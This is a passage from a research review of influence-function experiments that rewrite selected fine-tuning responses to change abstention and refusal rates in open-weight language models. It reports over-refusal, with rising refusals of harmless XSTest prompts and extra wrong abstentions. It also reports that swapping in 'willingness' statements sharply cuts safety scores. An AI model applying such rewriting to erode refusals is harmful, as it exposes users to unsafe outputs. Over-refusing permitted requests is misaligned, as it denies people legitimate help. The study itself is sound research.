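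## Rewriting the top-ranked documents instead of removing them

If removing the top-ranked documents has no measurable effect on the behavior rate, the ranking may have picked the wrong documents, or deletion may have been too weak an intervention. To tell these apart, Luo and colleagues tested three interventions on the same set of documents: deleting them, doubling their weight in training, and keeping the prompts but replacing the responses.

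### Why a new response can do more than a deletion

An influence score makes a prediction for any change in a document's weight. If training multiplies the loss on every document in a set S by α, the first-order prediction is that the measurement function f changes by

((α − 1)/N) Σ_{i in S} sᵢ

Deletion means α = 0 and doubling means α = 2, so their effects should be equal and opposite.

Replacing a response amounts to deleting one document and adding another with the same prompt. Let sᵢ′ be the score that document i would have with its new response, calculated on the same trained model. From Koh and Liang's formula for altered training examples, the predicted change in f is

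(sᵢ′ − sᵢ)/N

The new response doesn't have to resemble the old one, because the derivative describes moving a little weight from one version of the document to the other.

The new response can affect the model far more than the old one did. *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) shows that, for a classifier with two labels, flipping an example's label has 1/(1 − p) times the predicted effect of deleting the example, where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the original label. The flip has twice the effect of deletion at p = 0.5 and 20 times at p = 0.95. When the model already fits an example, the original label produces only a small gradient, so deleting the example has little effect, but the opposite label produces a large gradient.

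Kong and colleagues relabeled training examples that they had identified as harmful to test performance using influence functions. With logistic regression, relabeling gave a lower test loss than discarding harmful examples on nine of ten datasets and the same loss on the tenth. With neural networks, relabeling did better than discarding in three of four tests and clearly worse in the other.

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) gives first-order estimates of how many training examples one must change to reverse a single prediction of a logistic regression. Across three datasets, the averages were 49 to 139 examples for relabeling and 412 to 637 for the better of two removal methods. Relabeling the chosen examples and retraining the model flipped the prediction in 51% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset.

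The same reasoning suggests that replacing a fluent answer with a refusal could affect the model much more than removing the answer would, although a language model's response is not a binary label.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same documents

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each for one pass through the same 64,000 examples from Tulu 3. The behavior they studied was abstention. Most of the 300 questions in the measurement function either have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and the example responses are short statements of uncertainty.

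They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and took 1,600 from each end, or 2.5% of the data, along with several random sets of the same size. One top-ranked example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal. A bottom-ranked example is a question about whether two obscure musical works are similar, followed by a long comparison.

To encourage abstention, Luo and colleagues replaced each response with one of 80 generic statements saying that the model cannot answer. To discourage it, they used 20 statements of willingness, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." These statements teach the model to promise an answer without giving one, which is not quite the same as teaching it to answer with false confidence.

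Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects on how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions. Neither reliably had a larger effect than doing the same to random examples. Some effects were in the opposite direction from what was expected, such as when deleting top-ranked examples sometimes made abstention more common. Using other weights, or 800 or 3,200 examples, did not produce a consistent effect either.

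The small budget may partly explain this, since redundancy among the remaining examples could easily hide the effect of changing 2.5% of the data. The experiment also measured a judged rate rather than f. If f had moved as predicted in the reweighted models but the rate had not changed, the problem would be the measurement function or the size of the change. If f had not moved either, the problem would be the scores.

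Rewriting moved the rate in both directions, by more than rewriting random examples did, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples. These are the rates of abstention on unanswerable questions after Luo and colleagues rewrote responses to encourage it:

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
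| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The selection advantage ranges from 1.9 to 15.6 points and exceeds four points in seven of eight comparisons. All runs share one data order, so any single gap could partly reflect that order, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern because the four models agree.

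The formula for replaced responses suggests that bottom-ranked examples should gain most from a switch to abstention, because the switch also removes a response that discouraged abstention. This happened on three models, but on Gemma the top-ranked examples gained more. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of Gemma's bottom 1,600 examples were also in the top 1,600 of each other model, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Some examples therefore scored as encouraging abstention on other models but as discouraging it on Gemma.

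A rate measured only on unanswerable questions makes the improvement look better than it was. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the bottom-ranked examples for OLMo 2 7B, abstention on these questions rose by 16 points, but the model still chose correctly between answering and abstaining on only 70% of all questions, the same as before. It must therefore have added roughly one wrong abstention for every right one. That is still better than abstaining more often regardless of the question, which would have added about two wrong abstentions for every right one, given the published rates. Luo and colleagues acknowledge some over-refusal but point out that, on every model, F1, which combines precision and recall, was higher than after random rewriting.

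Scores on math and common-sense tests changed little beyond what random rewriting caused, on the one model that Luo and colleagues checked.

### Refusals of harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with refusals of harmful requests as the target. The first three columns below are scores on tests with harmful requests, where higher means safer. XSTest tests for refusals of harmless requests, and higher scores are also better.

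| Intervention | Examples | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak, harmful | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.1 | 93.7 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Top-ranked | 85.9 | 95.2 | 88.0 | 25.2 |
| | Bottom-ranked | 83.8 | 94.7 | 83.1 | 36.8 |
| | Random | 84.4 | 91.7 | 79.5 | 50.4 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Top-ranked | 41.6 | 51.4 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
| | Bottom-ranked | 58.4 | 65.7 | 47.1 | 42.0 |
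| | Random | 63.1 | 67.7 | 34.6 | 44.4 |
| Doubled weight | Top-ranked | 81.6 | 92.4 | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| | Bottom-ranked | 86.3 | 93.5 | 78.4 | 54.4 |
| | Random | 85.3 | 93.5 | 79.3 | 52.4 |
| Deleted | Top-ranked | 82.5 | 94.7 | 78.4 | 47.2 |
| | Bottom-ranked | 82.5 | 93.2 | 78.4 | 51.6 |
| | Random | 80.6 | 92.1 | 76.3 | 60.0 |

Removing the top-ranked examples again did not have the expected effect. It should have made the model less safe than removing random examples did, but the model scored slightly higher on all three tests with harmful requests.

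Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score by 8.5 points more than rewriting random ones. The advantage was 3.5 points on WildGuardTest and only 1.5 on HarmBench. Rewriting examples to express compliance had much larger effects, but the ranking explains only part of them. Adding statements of willingness to a random 2.5% of the data lowered the HarmBench score by 21 points. Adding them to the top-ranked examples lowered it by 21.5 points more, but lowered the WildJailbreak score hardly more than adding them to random ones did.

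When Luo and colleagues rewrote the top-ranked examples as refusals, safety improved, but the XSTest score fell from 51.6 to 25.2. The score hardly changed when they rewrote random examples instead. They interpret the drop as a substantial rise in refusals of harmless requests, and suggest that their 300 harmful prompts covered too broad a target.

That reading is plausible, but the size of the problem is uncertain. The XSTest score also fell when the new responses encouraged compliance, even though such training should make refusals rarer. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts, where a higher score is supposed to mean better behavior, the score rose from 64.4 to 76.4 after training on refusals and fell after training on compliance. At least one of these measures seems to reflect something besides over-refusal.

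### Documents that leave little to change

For the abstention experiment, Luo and colleagues also trained a probe to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the model's activations. They chose the training examples that lay furthest in the unanswerable direction and rewrote the same number as before. When the new responses discouraged abstention, rewriting these examples worked about as well as rewriting those chosen by the influence ranking. When the new responses encouraged abstention, rewriting the probe-selected examples had little effect.

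Luo and colleagues suggest that many of the examples selected by the probe already contained an abstention, so replacing it with another abstention changed almost nothing (sᵢ′ was close to sᵢ). Examples from both ends of the influence ranking also lay further than average in the unanswerable direction, but they were less extreme than the probe's, and presumably more of their responses gave an answer.

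The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Some top-ranked examples also abstain already, such as the one about Alice's social security number, yet rewriting the top-ranked set raised abstention by 4 to 15 points more than rewriting random examples. Counting the abstentions in each set before rewriting would show how much of this difference they explain.

On the smallest model, Luo and colleagues compared influence with other ways to choose examples, including TRAK, gradient similarity, gradient size and training loss. By the later checkpoints, influence had the largest effects, and most of the other methods stayed much closer to random selection when the new responses encouraged abstention. Gradient similarity worked nearly as well as EK-FAC when Paulo and colleagues deleted bad advice, so the value of the curvature correction may depend on the intervention.

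Ranking examples by the absolute value of their influence scores also worked well. This makes sense for rewriting, because the new response replaces whatever the old one taught. The result also means that much of the success does not depend on whether the original example helped or hurt, which is what attribution is supposed to determine.

### Predicted influence and leverage

Luo and colleagues describe the selected examples as having behavioral "leverage", meaning that new responses to these prompts change the behavior a lot. This leverage, which is unrelated to statistical leverage, depends on sᵢ′ − sᵢ, while the predicted effect of deletion depends only on sᵢ.

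Suppose a new response would change one document's score from 3 to 4 and another's from 1 to 10. Deleting the first document has three times the predicted effect of deleting the second, but rewriting the second has nine times the predicted effect of rewriting the first. Even a document with a score of zero, whose removal would not change the model's behavior, could have a large effect if rewritten. Successful rewriting therefore shows that the ranking identifies documents where new supervision is effective, but it does not confirm that those documents caused the original behavior.

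The content of the new supervision also matters. Swapping preference labels and inserting refusals both teach the model something new, whereas stripping bold type from training documents only removes a signal. In Rosser and Lee's experiment, stripping bold type did not change the habit. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to design small edits to existing documents, but these edits had only weak effects on language models.

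A simpler reading of Luo and colleagues' results is that the ranking selects prompts that resemble the evaluation prompts. Teaching a model to abstain on strange or unanswerable questions would make it abstain on other such questions, whatever the original responses had taught it. Koh and Liang's analysis of logistic regression shows how influence scores could reflect this resemblance. In their analysis, the size of a score is the product of the model's error on the training example, its error on the test example, and the similarity of the two inputs after a correction for curvature. The sign depends on whether the labels agree and whether the corrected similarity is positive or negative. Inputs similar to the test input can therefore fill both ends of the ranking, and changing the label turns a harmful example into a helpful one.

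Some of the evidence Luo and colleagues offer for precision fits this reading equally well. Abstention rose most on the kinds of questions that made up the majority of the 300 used for scoring. On questions with missing context, rewriting the influence-ranked examples did not consistently beat rewriting random ones. A ranking calculated on the smallest model also generally beat random selection on the other three models. We would expect this if the ranking had found documents about a certain kind of question rather than quirks of one model.

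The random control cannot show whether resemblance is the whole explanation, because most random prompts are ordinary requests. The probe is a better control, since it selects questions that the model represents as unanswerable. Its selections encouraged abstention only weakly, which is some evidence that resemblance is not the whole explanation, but this may be because some of the selected responses already abstained. The poor results for gradient similarity are further evidence, though gradients reflect the responses as well as the prompts.

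A search by text similarity would be a more direct control. Researchers could embed the 300 questions, find the 1,600 training prompts closest to them, and rewrite those responses. In a stricter version, an LLM judge would first discard any example whose response already abstains. If this worked as well as the influence ranking, a developer who wanted more abstention would not need to compute gradients.

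Influence functions also predict the effect of rewriting an example, and this prediction can be tested. Luo and colleagues replaced the responses in selected examples with abstentions and recalculated the scores, holding the trained model and its curvature fixed. The scores rose, and those of the bottom-ranked examples rose most, from negative to positive. An increase was likely anyway, because the new responses closely resemble the statements of uncertainty that define f. A harder test would be to rank every training example by the change in its score, sᵢ′ − sᵢ, rewrite sets from different parts of that ranking, and compare the predicted changes in f with those measured after retraining.
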